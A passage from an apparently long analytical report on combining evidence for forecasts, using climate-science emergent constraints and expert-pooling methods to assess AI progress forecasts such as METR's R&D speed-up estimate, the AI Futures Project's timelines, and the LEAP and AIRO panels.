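C dT/dt = F − λT − εγ(T − D)

C₀ dD/dt = γ(T − D).

Here D is the warming of the deep ocean, C₀ is its heat capacity, γ sets how fast heat moves into it, and ε adjusts how strongly this affects the surface. The researchers ran 50 versions of each model with different settings. Heating rose by 0.05 watts per square meter each year for 140 years, then stayed constant for another 140.

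Warming after 70 years predicted warming after 140 years well in both ensembles, but it predicted warming after 280 years well only in the one-layer ensemble. The difference was larger for the variability measure ψ, which was a strong predictor in the one-layer ensemble but had little or no correlation with warming after 280 years in the two-layer ensemble.

A calculation with settings inside their ranges shows how far wrong the simple ensemble can be. Without random noise, any one-layer version that has warmed by 1.6°C after 70 years will have warmed by 3.5°C to 3.8°C after 280. Two versions with a deep ocean, both with C = 2 and ε = 1, can differ much more. The first has λ = 1.8, γ = 0.5 and C₀ = 50, and the second has λ = 0.6, γ = 2 and C₀ = 300. Both also warm by about 1.6°C in 70 years, and they are still within about 0.2°C of each other after 140. After 280 years, the first has warmed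 by 3.7°C and the second by just over 5°C. A researcher with only the one-layer ensemble would report a narrow range that excludes the second case.

A constraint's exposure to this error depends on how closely the measurement resembles what it is meant to predict. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint, although some constraints are a mix.

| Kind of constraint | Climate example | When it misleads |
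|---|---|---|
| Trend persistence: the past and future parts of one trend | Past warming predicts future warming | Every model omits something that will bend the trend |
| Process isolation: one process that explains most of the disagreement | The behavior of low clouds predicts sensitivity | Every model represents that process badly |
| Frequency substitution: the response to a different, usually faster, influence | Year-to-year variability predicts long-term warming | The fast and slow responses are linked only in the models |

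Trend persistence relies least on the models' structure, but a process missing from most models can still make it fail. For example, a shortage of nitrogen can limit how much carbon plants take up, yet only one model in the generation used for many published constraints included this effect. If nitrogen limits uptake more in the future than it did in the past, a trend that the other models agree on will be wrong.

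### Two ways to build an AI constraint

Applying the method to AI is an inference, and it could be done in two quite different ways. The first treats AI systems as the ensemble. Suppose researchers repeated the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues with ten AI systems and found that the help each system gave correlated with its score on a cheap biology test. They could then use the next system's test score alone to estimate how much it would help. Unlike a climate projection, this estimate could be checked within months by another trial.

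Apart from the cost of ten trials, the main difficulty is that newer systems do better at almost everything. Suppose the cheap test and the hazardous ability each correlate at 0.9 with general ability and at 0.85 with each other. Among systems of equal general ability, their correlation is only (0.85 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) = 0.21. The cheap test would then provide little information beyond what a general benchmark provides, and the curves that link one benchmark to another already use that information. The test would also predict poorly for a system with an unusual skill, or for one whose developer had removed dangerous material from its training data.

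The other way is to treat the runs of a forecasting model as the ensemble, where each run simulates one future with one choice of settings. The forecaster compares each run with something measurable today, discards those that don't match, and bases the forecast on the rest. This is closer to the climate method, because the quantity being forecast lies in the future and exists only in simulations. The AI Futures Project took this approach.

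### METR's estimate of faster progress

The observation came from METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

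The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before. The result depends a good deal on the method of comparison.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier pace | Part due to AI, if AI explains 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.3) |
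| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Systems from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would be no surprise) | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.4) |

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. The last column of the table applies that share on a logarithmic scale, so a doubling becomes 2^0.8 = 1.74. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is also confident that Anthropic did not get this speed-up just by adding computing power faster.

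METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its systems may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Data on recent internal systems raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public systems can argue that there was a single jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change of pace.

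Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, though METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions. For a forecaster outside the company, the estimate is therefore partly a measurement and partly the judgment of a few experts who have seen data nobody else can examine.

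### What the AI Futures Project did with it

The project's forecasting model simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. By August 2026 the team had added ways to set the model's parameters using AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported slightly earlier dates and said they felt "somewhat more confident".

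METR published its estimate less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Different team members had chosen the settings for several versions of the model. Even the most aggressive, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had given a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up that large in November 2026.

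The team kept the model as it was and selected the runs that matched the new figure. They also made several simpler forecasts of when a company will have a superhuman AI researcher, which means roughly that the company would rather rely on AI systems alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
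| The same, and a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much each gain in ability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The straight-line forecast, which assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, gives July or September depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters.

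After weighing all this, every member of the team expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. The METR report was the biggest reason for the change.

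Others who read the same report drew milder conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also questions whether forecasts should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

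### How surprising was the estimate?

The figure of under 4% refers to the true speed-up. METR's estimate has its own error and may be too high, so a high estimate is less surprising than a high true value.

Suppose an ensemble of model runs has lognormally distributed speed-ups, with a median of 1.2 and a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's overall range is about 1.2 to 2.4. A forecaster can use this range to weight each run by how well it fits the estimate of 1.7, rather than discarding every run that differs from it.

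| How the forecaster treats the estimate of 1.7 | Earlier chance of an estimate at least this high | Central speed-up after the update |
|---|---|---|
| As exact | 4% | 1.7 |
| With 1.2 to 2.4 as a 95% interval | 9% | 1.5 |
| With 1.2 to 2.4 as an 80% interval | 14% | 1.4 |

If the model's original spread was reasonable, a filter set at exactly 1.7 therefore makes a larger correction than METR's evidence supports. But if the original runs understated the uncertainty about speed-ups, the weighted update stays too close to them, and 1.7 could be closer to the truth. The forecaster also shouldn't count METR's report again when combining the filter's result with the simpler extrapolations, most of which also rely on recent data from Anthropic.

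### Parameters, structure or weight

Forecasters can respond to a surprise of this size by changing the model's parameters, rebuilding its structure, or giving it less weight relative to other sources. Filtering changes only the parameters. Every surviving run uses the same equations, so the runs resemble an ensemble from a single climate model. In such a set, almost any measurement will seem to narrow the forecast.

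In the typical run that survives the filter, the model reaches a speed-up of 1.7 with AI systems that already have the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is partly why the filtered date is earlier than the straight-line forecast. But the real speed-up could have come from something else, such as much faster coding and many more experiments at once. If so, the filter raised the wrong parameter to make up for a missing process, just as a climate model with a one-layer ocean can match past warming and still get the future wrong. METR's November 20 update covers limits in AI systems' judgment as well as their strengths, so the level of research taste is at least open to question.

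There is some reason to suspect the model's structure or priors, and not just bad luck. The project had lowered its assumed speed-ups a year earlier, and the new evidence suggests the model went wrong there. Lifland and colleagues considered new parameter values and changes to the model, but they describe their analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

Reducing the model's weight is harder to justify. Events that a well-calibrated model puts at 4% should still happen about once in 25 independent predictions. The size of any reduction should depend on the probability that other sources gave the same event. If another source gave it 20%, the model's weight relative to that source should fall by a factor of five, so two sources that began with equal weight would end up with one sixth and five sixths. But few other sources did better. Extrapolating the old trend allowed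 for no speed-up at all. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic was an exception, having estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report.

Cutting the weight can even move the combined forecast in the wrong direction. In the running example, suppose news arrives that progress is faster than both extrapolations predicted. If revising the extrapolations raises the pair's average from 0.78 to 0.86, the average by kind of evidence rises from 0.46 to 0.49. If the forecaster instead halves the pair's weight as a penalty for the mistake, the average falls to 0.40 and the forecast moves later, because the remaining sources predicted even slower progress.

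For the AI Futures Project's model, a sensible response is to weight the runs by METR's full range, keep the model among the sources, and widen its forecast to allow for the possibility that its structure is wrong. The simpler extrapolations run from July 2027 to mid-2028, while the filtered median is February 2027, which gives a rough idea of how much to widen it. The team's conclusion that the date probably falls in 2027 already moves away from relying on the filtered result alone.

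### Tests for a proposed constraint

A proposed AI constraint should come with a mechanism that researchers can test separately from the forecast. To guard against chance relationships, Williamson and colleagues recommend a theory that makes its own falsifiable predictions. For the filtered model, the obvious candidate is research taste. Researchers could ask AI systems and median human researchers to choose between proposed experiments, then run the experiments and compare how often each group picked the more useful one. If the AI systems did much worse, the surviving runs would have produced the right speed-up through the wrong mechanism.

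The relationship should also hold for AI systems that were not used to find it. Holding out one system at random is too easy a test, because closely related systems stay in the sample. Holding out all of one developer's systems, or every system released after some date, is a better test. For a constraint based on simulated runs, the equivalent is to publish what the surviving runs predict for the next few months. A run that matches both 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November implies a specific speed-up for the following spring, which METR or another evaluator could measure. Results from a second company would be even more informative, since the lower figure of 1.4 came from including other developers.

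Forecasters then need to repeat the exercise with models that differ in structure, not only in their settings. Epoch AI did something similar when it studied whether AI capabilities had accelerated, comparing seven curve shapes that included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning systems and other systems, a line with a break, and an exponential. A constraint that gives similar dates under most of these shapes deserves more trust than one that works only with a particular curve. If the dates differ, the forecast should include the spread between them and some allowance for what all the structures leave out.

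Finally, the observation has to be accurate and measure the same thing as the model's output. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks at one company, while a superhuman AI researcher would also have to handle vague problems that no benchmark covers. Accuracy alone makes a large difference. Suppose the speed-up in the invented ensemble above has a correlation of 0.9 with the logarithm of the time remaining until the threshold. A forecaster who treated 1.7 as exact would report a range 56% narrower than before. With METR's actual uncertainty, the range would narrow by only 16% to 27%.

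## Expert judgment as an input and as the final aggregator

The AI Futures Project team settled on 2027 by using their judgment to combine filtered model runs and several extrapolations, so the experts did the aggregating. In the running example, the expert panel is instead one of four inputs that a forecaster combines with a formula. Either arrangement can work, but if a panel has already taken the extrapolations into account, averaging its forecast with them counts the trend data twice.

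### Counting the same chart twice

Treating the expert's forecast as data shows how large the error can be. The forecaster estimates how many times more likely the expert would be to give this forecast if a crossing is coming than if it isn't, and multiplies the odds of a crossing by that ratio.

Suppose the forecaster starts at even odds and sees a trend chart that is four times as likely to look this way if a crossing is coming as it would be otherwise. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. An expert has separate evidence, from laboratory work, that is half as likely if a crossing is coming. Together, the two pieces of evidence give odds of 4 × ½ = 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. If the expert also starts at even odds, the expert will say 0.33 without having seen the chart and 0.67 after seeing it.

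| | Expert says | Correct answer | Multiplying the expert's odds by the chart's | Averaging the expert with the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert has not seen the chart | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Expert has seen the chart | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

In the second row, the expert's forecast is already the right answer, and adding the chart again makes it worse. The forecaster can avoid this by asking how surprising the expert's answer is to someone who has the chart:

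new odds = odds given the chart × P(answer | crossing, chart) / P(answer | no crossing, chart).

The last ratio is ½ for the expert who says 0.67 after seeing the chart, because 0.67 is lower than the chart alone would suggest.

With more than one expert, the correct probability can lie outside the range of their forecasts. Suppose the chart implies a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, and two experts who have seen it each have independent evidence that halves the odds. Each expert forecasts 0.67. Combining both pieces of evidence halves the odds twice, to 4 × ½ × ½ = 1, which is a probability of 0.50. Averaging the chart's forecast with the experts' can't produce this answer, because 0.50 is lower than all three forecasts.

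In the running example, the forecast depends heavily on what the panel had seen. If its members had seen all the other sources and weighed them well, the forecast should be the panel's 0.20. If the three kinds of evidence had nothing in common, and each source was accurate and had started from even odds, multiplying their odds would give 0.37. The average by kind of evidence, 0.46, is higher than both, but it can still be reasonable because it doesn't assume, as the other two calculations do, that the panel's 0.20 is completely reliable.

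A forecaster who wants the panel as an input should therefore ask for its estimates before showing it anything else or letting the experts discuss the question. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 studies that applied the Delphi method to the future of AI. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. This can correct misunderstandings, but it also gives everyone the same information. In the pilot study on malware, the five experts' final estimates for the hardest task split cleanly by discussion group, so they seem closer to two independent opinions than five.

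### Linear and logarithmic pools

The weighted averages so far are linear pools, because they average the probabilities themselves. A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds instead:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σᵢ wᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

The four sources in the running example have log odds of 1.39, 1.15, −0.41 and −1.39. Their equally weighted average is 0.19, which corresponds to a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.54 from the linear pool. Weighting each kind of evidence equally, instead of each source, gives 0.46 with both pools. So in this example the choice of pool matters far less than the weight given to the trend data.

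The choice of pooling method matters more when some probabilities are close to zero. In a set of forecasts about possible precursors of existential risk, three members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave 10%, 2% and 0.8% for unintentional biological and chemical dangers. The group's combined figure was 2.6%, matching a logarithmic pool. A linear pool would have given 4.3%, because the 10% forecast dominates it.

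Unlike the linear pool, the logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose two equally weighted sources put the probability of crossing a capability threshold at 0.80 and 0.20, and a new test result is four times as likely if the threshold will be crossed as if it won't. Pooling first gives 0.50 with either method, and the test result raises this to 0.80. Updating first changes the two forecasts to 0.94 and 0.50. Their logarithmic pool is again 0.80, but their linear pool is 0.72.

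The linear pool, on the other hand, doesn't depend on how finely the question divides up the possible outcomes. Suppose two sources forecast the date of a crossing:

| | By the end of 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Source 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Linear pool | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Both sources assign a probability of 0.80 to a crossing by the end of 2030, and so does the linear pool. The logarithmic pool gives 0.73 because it penalizes outcomes on which the sources disagree. It would also have given 0.80 if the forecast had covered only whether the crossing happens by the end of 2030.

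Christian Genest proved in 1984 that, under mild conditions and with at least three possible outcomes, only a rule that gives one source all the weight can have both properties.

The choice between a linear and a logarithmic pool should depend on why the sources disagree. A linear pool suits rival views when one of them is probably about right, such as a steady trend and an imminent shortage of computing power, because it keeps both possibilities open. A logarithmic pool suits sources that have judged the same evidence with independent errors, but it is riskier when a source is overconfident. For the analyst who expected a crossing in 18 months (standard deviation 3) and the panel that expected it in 48 (standard deviation 12), an equally weighted logarithmic pool gives about 20 months with a standard deviation of 4.1, compared with 17.4 for the linear pool. A logarithmic pool also assigns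 zero probability to any outcome that a single source with positive weight considers impossible.

### Pushing the forecast away from 50%

Averages are often too cautious when experts have different information. If two experts start at even odds and each has separate evidence that doubles them, each says 0.67. Someone with both pieces of evidence would say 0.80, but either pool gives 0.67. Extremizing corrects this by multiplying the pooled log odds by a number d greater than 1:

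ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = d ln(p/(1 − p)).

Here d = 2 gives the right answer. In general, d should be 1 if the experts all have the same information and can be as high as the number of experts if they share none. If they share some, the effective number of sources is a rough guide.

Extremizing has a good record on ordinary questions. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency in the early 2010s, extremized its pooled forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research on AI forecasters, reports that 86% of the winning bots in a fall 2025 tournament combined several forecasts, and that recalibrating forecasts afterwards is worthwhile. Recalibration has the same effect as extremizing when its constant b is above 1. These forecasters can use many resolved questions to estimate how much to extremize, but no such set of questions exists for capability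 thresholds.

The formula also assumes that the experts all started from 50%. The two experts who had seen the trend chart both said 0.67, as did the two who had not. For the pair who had seen it, extremizing with d = 2 gives 0.80, but the correct answer was 0.50, because their forecasts should be extremized away from the chart's 0.80. Rare events pose a similar problem. Applying d = 2 to Samotsvety's 2.6% would reduce it to 0.07%, although nothing suggests that its members started at even odds and each found separate reasons to lower their estimates.

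In the running example, extremizing with d = 2 raises the plain logarithmic pool from 0.55 to 0.59 and lowers the pool by kind of evidence from 0.46 to 0.41. This doubles the gap between them and leaves open how many votes the trend data should get.

### Testing the experts first

Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in 1991, weights experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

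Let N be the number of questions, sᵢ the share of true values that fell in bin i, and pᵢ the share that should have. The analyst calculates

D = 2N Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate percentiles would get a D at least this large by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A separate information score is higher for experts who concentrate their probability in a narrower part of the plausible range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The combined forecast is a linear pool, which is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

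Suppose one expert answers ten questions, and the numbers of true values in the four bins are 1, 4, 4 and 1. D is then 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. A second expert gives much narrower ranges, with an information score three times as high, but the bin counts are 3, 2, 3 and 2, so D is 10.6 and the calibration score is only 0.014. The first expert gets 95% of the weight. Inverse-variance weighting would have favored the second because it uses the stated ranges without checking their accuracy.

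With ten questions, though, the scores depend a lot on luck. If an expert's percentiles are accurate, their calibration score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two such experts with equal information scores would therefore get weights that differ by a factor of three or more about a third of the time.

Researchers have disagreed about whether performance weights help on new questions. In 2008, Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time in 14 studies and found that the weights had no significant advantage over equal weights. Defenders of the model objected that this procedure is biased against it, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that question. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke divided the test questions in 33 studies into training and test sets in many different ways. Performance weights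 beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If there were no difference between the methods, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. That is fairly strong evidence, although the comparison used the model's own scoring system and Cooke had invented the model.

The test questions also have to resemble the real ones. For dangerous capabilities, benchmark questions are plentiful, but skill at forecasting benchmarks did not carry over to forecasting how novices would perform in a laboratory. Unpublished results would make better test questions. Before releasing a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, researchers could ask experts to predict the success rate for each task and use their answers to set the experts' weights.

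### Combining the evidence on climate sensitivity

In 2020, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, gave the fullest example of experts acting as the final aggregator. Twenty-five scientists combined evidence from physical processes such as cloud formation, from warming since the industrial revolution, and from ancient climates. They did not vote on a number. They worked out how probable each body of evidence would be at every possible sensitivity, and then multiplied:

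p(λ | all evidence) ∝ p(λ | processes) × p(warming record | λ) × p(ancient climates | λ).

As before, λ is the extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming, and the sensitivity is the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide, divided by λ. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The process evidence put λ at 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.44, which on its own implies a likely sensitivity of 2.3°C to 4.6°C.

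Multiplying evidence can give a very different answer from averaging forecasts. In an example from the assessment, one line of evidence shows that the sensitivity is above 3°C and another shows that it is between 0°C and 4°C, so together they put it between 3°C and 4°C. A linear pool of two forecasts, each based on one line of evidence, would still give probability to values that the other line had ruled out.

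The calculation has no explicit weights. A line of evidence has more influence if its likelihood is narrower. The scientists therefore had to judge how wide to make each likelihood, including how much to allow for errors in the physical models. They warn that underestimating the uncertainty in any one line would make an important difference to the result.

Multiplying the lines of evidence also requires their errors to be independent, which the assessment examines in unusual detail. Climate modelers know how much the world has warmed and may have rejected models that disagreed, so using their models as evidence could count the warming record twice. An expert's forecast has the same problem if the expert has already seen the trend chart. Sherwood and colleagues therefore also drew the process evidence from satellite observations and detailed cloud simulations, and did not rely on the climate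 models' own sensitivities.

They also asked whether a shared error would bias two lines of evidence in the same direction or in opposite ones. If the heating from carbon dioxide is stronger than they thought, the warming record implies a lower sensitivity and ancient climates a higher one, so the errors partly cancel. They ignored such cases, which if anything makes the final range too wide. The most worrying shared error concerned which parts of the ocean warm fastest, because a mistake there would bias the process evidence and the warming record in the same direction. To test its effect, they assumed that half the variance in the correction for ocean warming patterns came from a shared error. The 90% range from those two lines of evidence widened only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C, because the errors specific to each line were much larger.

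Finally, they repeated the whole calculation under different assumptions.

| Calculation | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without process evidence | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without the warming record | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without ancient warm periods | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
| Without ancient cold periods | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Prior with all sensitivities up to 20°C equally likely | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
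| More room for surprises in many of the inputs | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–4.9 |
| With emergent constraints added | 2.7–4.0 | 2.4–4.8 |

They concluded that the 66% range stays within 2.3°C to 4.5°C under any reasonable alternative. The choice of prior changed the upper end most, and no evidence could settle that choice.

The assessment left emergent constraints out of the main calculation. The scientists reviewed 17 constraints, whose central estimates of climate sensitivity all lay between 2.8°C and 4.2°C. But many had no confirmed mechanism or had not held up in other ensembles, and it was unclear how independent they were of the process evidence. An earlier study had found that four out of five constraints from older ensembles had no skill in a newer one.

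The scientists therefore merged all 17 constraints into a single likelihood, about 40% wider than that of the process evidence, and used it only as a test. Including it moved the 66% range up by 0.1°C. If they had instead treated the constraints as independent and multiplied 17 likelihoods of that width, the combined constraints would have been three times as precise as the process evidence and would have dominated the result.

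AI forecasters could adopt much of this procedure, although that is an inference from its use in climate science. The main obstacle is that they have no equivalent of the physical equation that links every line of evidence to the same λ. They can still easily leave out one kind of evidence at a time, which in the running example shows how little the sources agree. The average by kind is 0.30 without the extrapolations, 0.49 without the evaluation-based estimate and 0.59 without the panel. In the climate assessment, leaving out any one of the four bodies of evidence in the table moved the central estimate of 3.1°C by at most 0.2°C.

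### A panel of experts and a panel of language models

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest regular survey of experts on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The institute chose prominent experts whom policymakers would likely consult. It usually reports the median, which counts every expert equally. It uses averages for scenario questions, because those probabilities have to add up to 100% and medians might not.

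A few extreme answers barely affect a median, but a median doesn't show how divided a panel is. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and a quarter gave less than 30%. If everyone in the top quarter had moved to 99%, the median would still have been 60%. Murphy and colleagues therefore also pool the experts' full distributions. Across all the questions that allowed it, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variance and individual experts' own uncertainty made up 49%, so a planner who used only the typical expert's range would miss about half the variance.

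Panelists also all see the same background information with a question. When the institute asked what share of US work hours would involve help from generative AI in 2030, it gave them a baseline of 2%. A newer version of the underlying study implied about 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% was nine times the baseline they saw but only about four times the newer figure. Adding more experts would not have removed this error, because they would all have seen the same baseline.

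Because the Forecasting Research Institute publishes its questions, outsiders can find mistakes. The 2025 paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030. These are different, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario expects most of the panel to choose something else. The institute later revised the report and its announcement, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

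A planner can avoid double counting by using expert forecasts that are conditional on the pace of AI progress. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers May and June 2026, experts gave separate probabilities for slow and rapid progress. The median chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2050 was 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If an extrapolation gives rapid progress a 50% chance, and slow progress is the only alternative, the combined probability is 3%. This calculation takes the pace of progress from the extrapolation and uses the experts only for the consequences. Averaging the extrapolation with the experts' overall forecast would also include their own view of the pace.

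In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute added a panel of language models, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The panel uses the four eligible systems with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with one from each model family, and reports the unweighted median of their forecasts (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). At launch, two came from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and two from Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5), so shared training data and methods could easily make their errors correlated.

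AIRO gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 6% chance by 2050, the median of four individual forecasts that ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The LEAP experts had given 2% on a similar question. The choice of pool affects AIRO's figure too. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so the published numbers imply a linear pool of just over 5% and a logarithmic pool of about 4.5%.

The institute selects the systems by general ability, not by their forecasting record. Some selection probably helps. In Wilson's comparison with professional forecasters on ordinary questions, the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12.08 points per question. AIRO also includes a conditional forecast that the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high if AI advances faster than expected. That forecast deserves less trust,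 because Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each system searches the web and submits a probability with a short rationale and its main sources. Each system therefore aggregates the information it finds, and if one of them reads the LEAP results, averaging AIRO with LEAP counts the experts' judgment twice. The lists of sources help outsiders spot this. Researchers could also block those pages and run the forecast again, which isn't possible with human experts.

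Even so, nobody can see how much weight a system gave each source. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose *LEAP*, a method unrelated to the expert panel of the same name, in which language models estimate likelihoods that are then aggregated. This is closer to the climate assessment because outsiders could challenge each likelihood separately.

### Weights set by hand

Some forecasters compare several methods and choose the weights themselves. In a 2023 review of forecasts of transformative AI, Epoch AI's staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it. Readers could change a weight and recalculate, but the weights were based on personal judgment rather than a track record. The forecasts are now mostly of historical interest.

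*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. Its supporting timelines forecast compared two methods, one that extended METR's time horizons and one that added estimates of the gaps between benchmarks and real work. The forecasters then gave final dates that also allowed for factors outside both methods, but published no formula for this step. Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

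Final judgments like these can depend heavily on one shared input. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Its reasons included a switch to the new version of METR's time-horizon test and results from newly tested systems. Anyone who then averaged this forecast with an extrapolation of time horizons would have counted the same revision twice.

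| Forecast | Who sets the weights | Rule | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues | The 25 scientists | Wider likelihoods for less trusted evidence | The equations, the widths and the effect of dropping each line of evidence |
| LEAP | Forecasting Research Institute | One vote per expert, usually through the median | The questions and the spread of answers, but not how each expert weighed the evidence |
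| AIRO | Forecasting Research Institute | One vote for each of four AI systems, through the median | Each system's forecast, rationale and main sources |
| Epoch AI's 2023 review | Epoch AI's staff | Personal trust in each forecast | The weights, but not whether they improve accuracy |
| Original *AI 2027* timelines | Each forecaster | Judgment after comparing two methods | The methods and final dates, but not the step between them |
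| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Each team member | Judgment after comparing model runs and extrapolations | The results of each method and the final judgment, but not the step between them |

Outsiders usually can't work out a forecaster's weights from the final number. In the running example, one forecaster could reach 0.46 by weighting the three kinds of evidence equally, and another could reach it by putting 45% on the extrapolations, 55% on the panel and nothing on the evaluation-based estimate. If a new evaluation then raised that estimate from 0.40 to 0.70, the first forecaster should move to 0.56 and the second should stay at 0.46. Forecasters who combine methods by judgment could make their reasoning much easier to check by stating in advance how much each possible result would change their forecast.

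## When the forecast must support a safety decision

A planner needs to know whether a forecast of 0.46 is high enough to act on, which depends on what a precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, and being unprepared when an AI system crosses the threshold costs L units. If the precaution works completely, acting costs 1 whatever happens, while waiting costs pL on average, where p is the probability of a crossing. Acting is therefore cheaper when

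p > 1/L.

| Loss if unprepared (L) | Act if the probability exceeds | Sources in the running example that favor acting | Plain average (0.54) | Average by kind (0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 | None | Wait | Wait |
| 2 | 0.50 | Both extrapolations | Act | Wait |
| 3 | 0.33 | All except the expert panel | Act | Act |
| 20 | 0.05 | All four | Act | Act |

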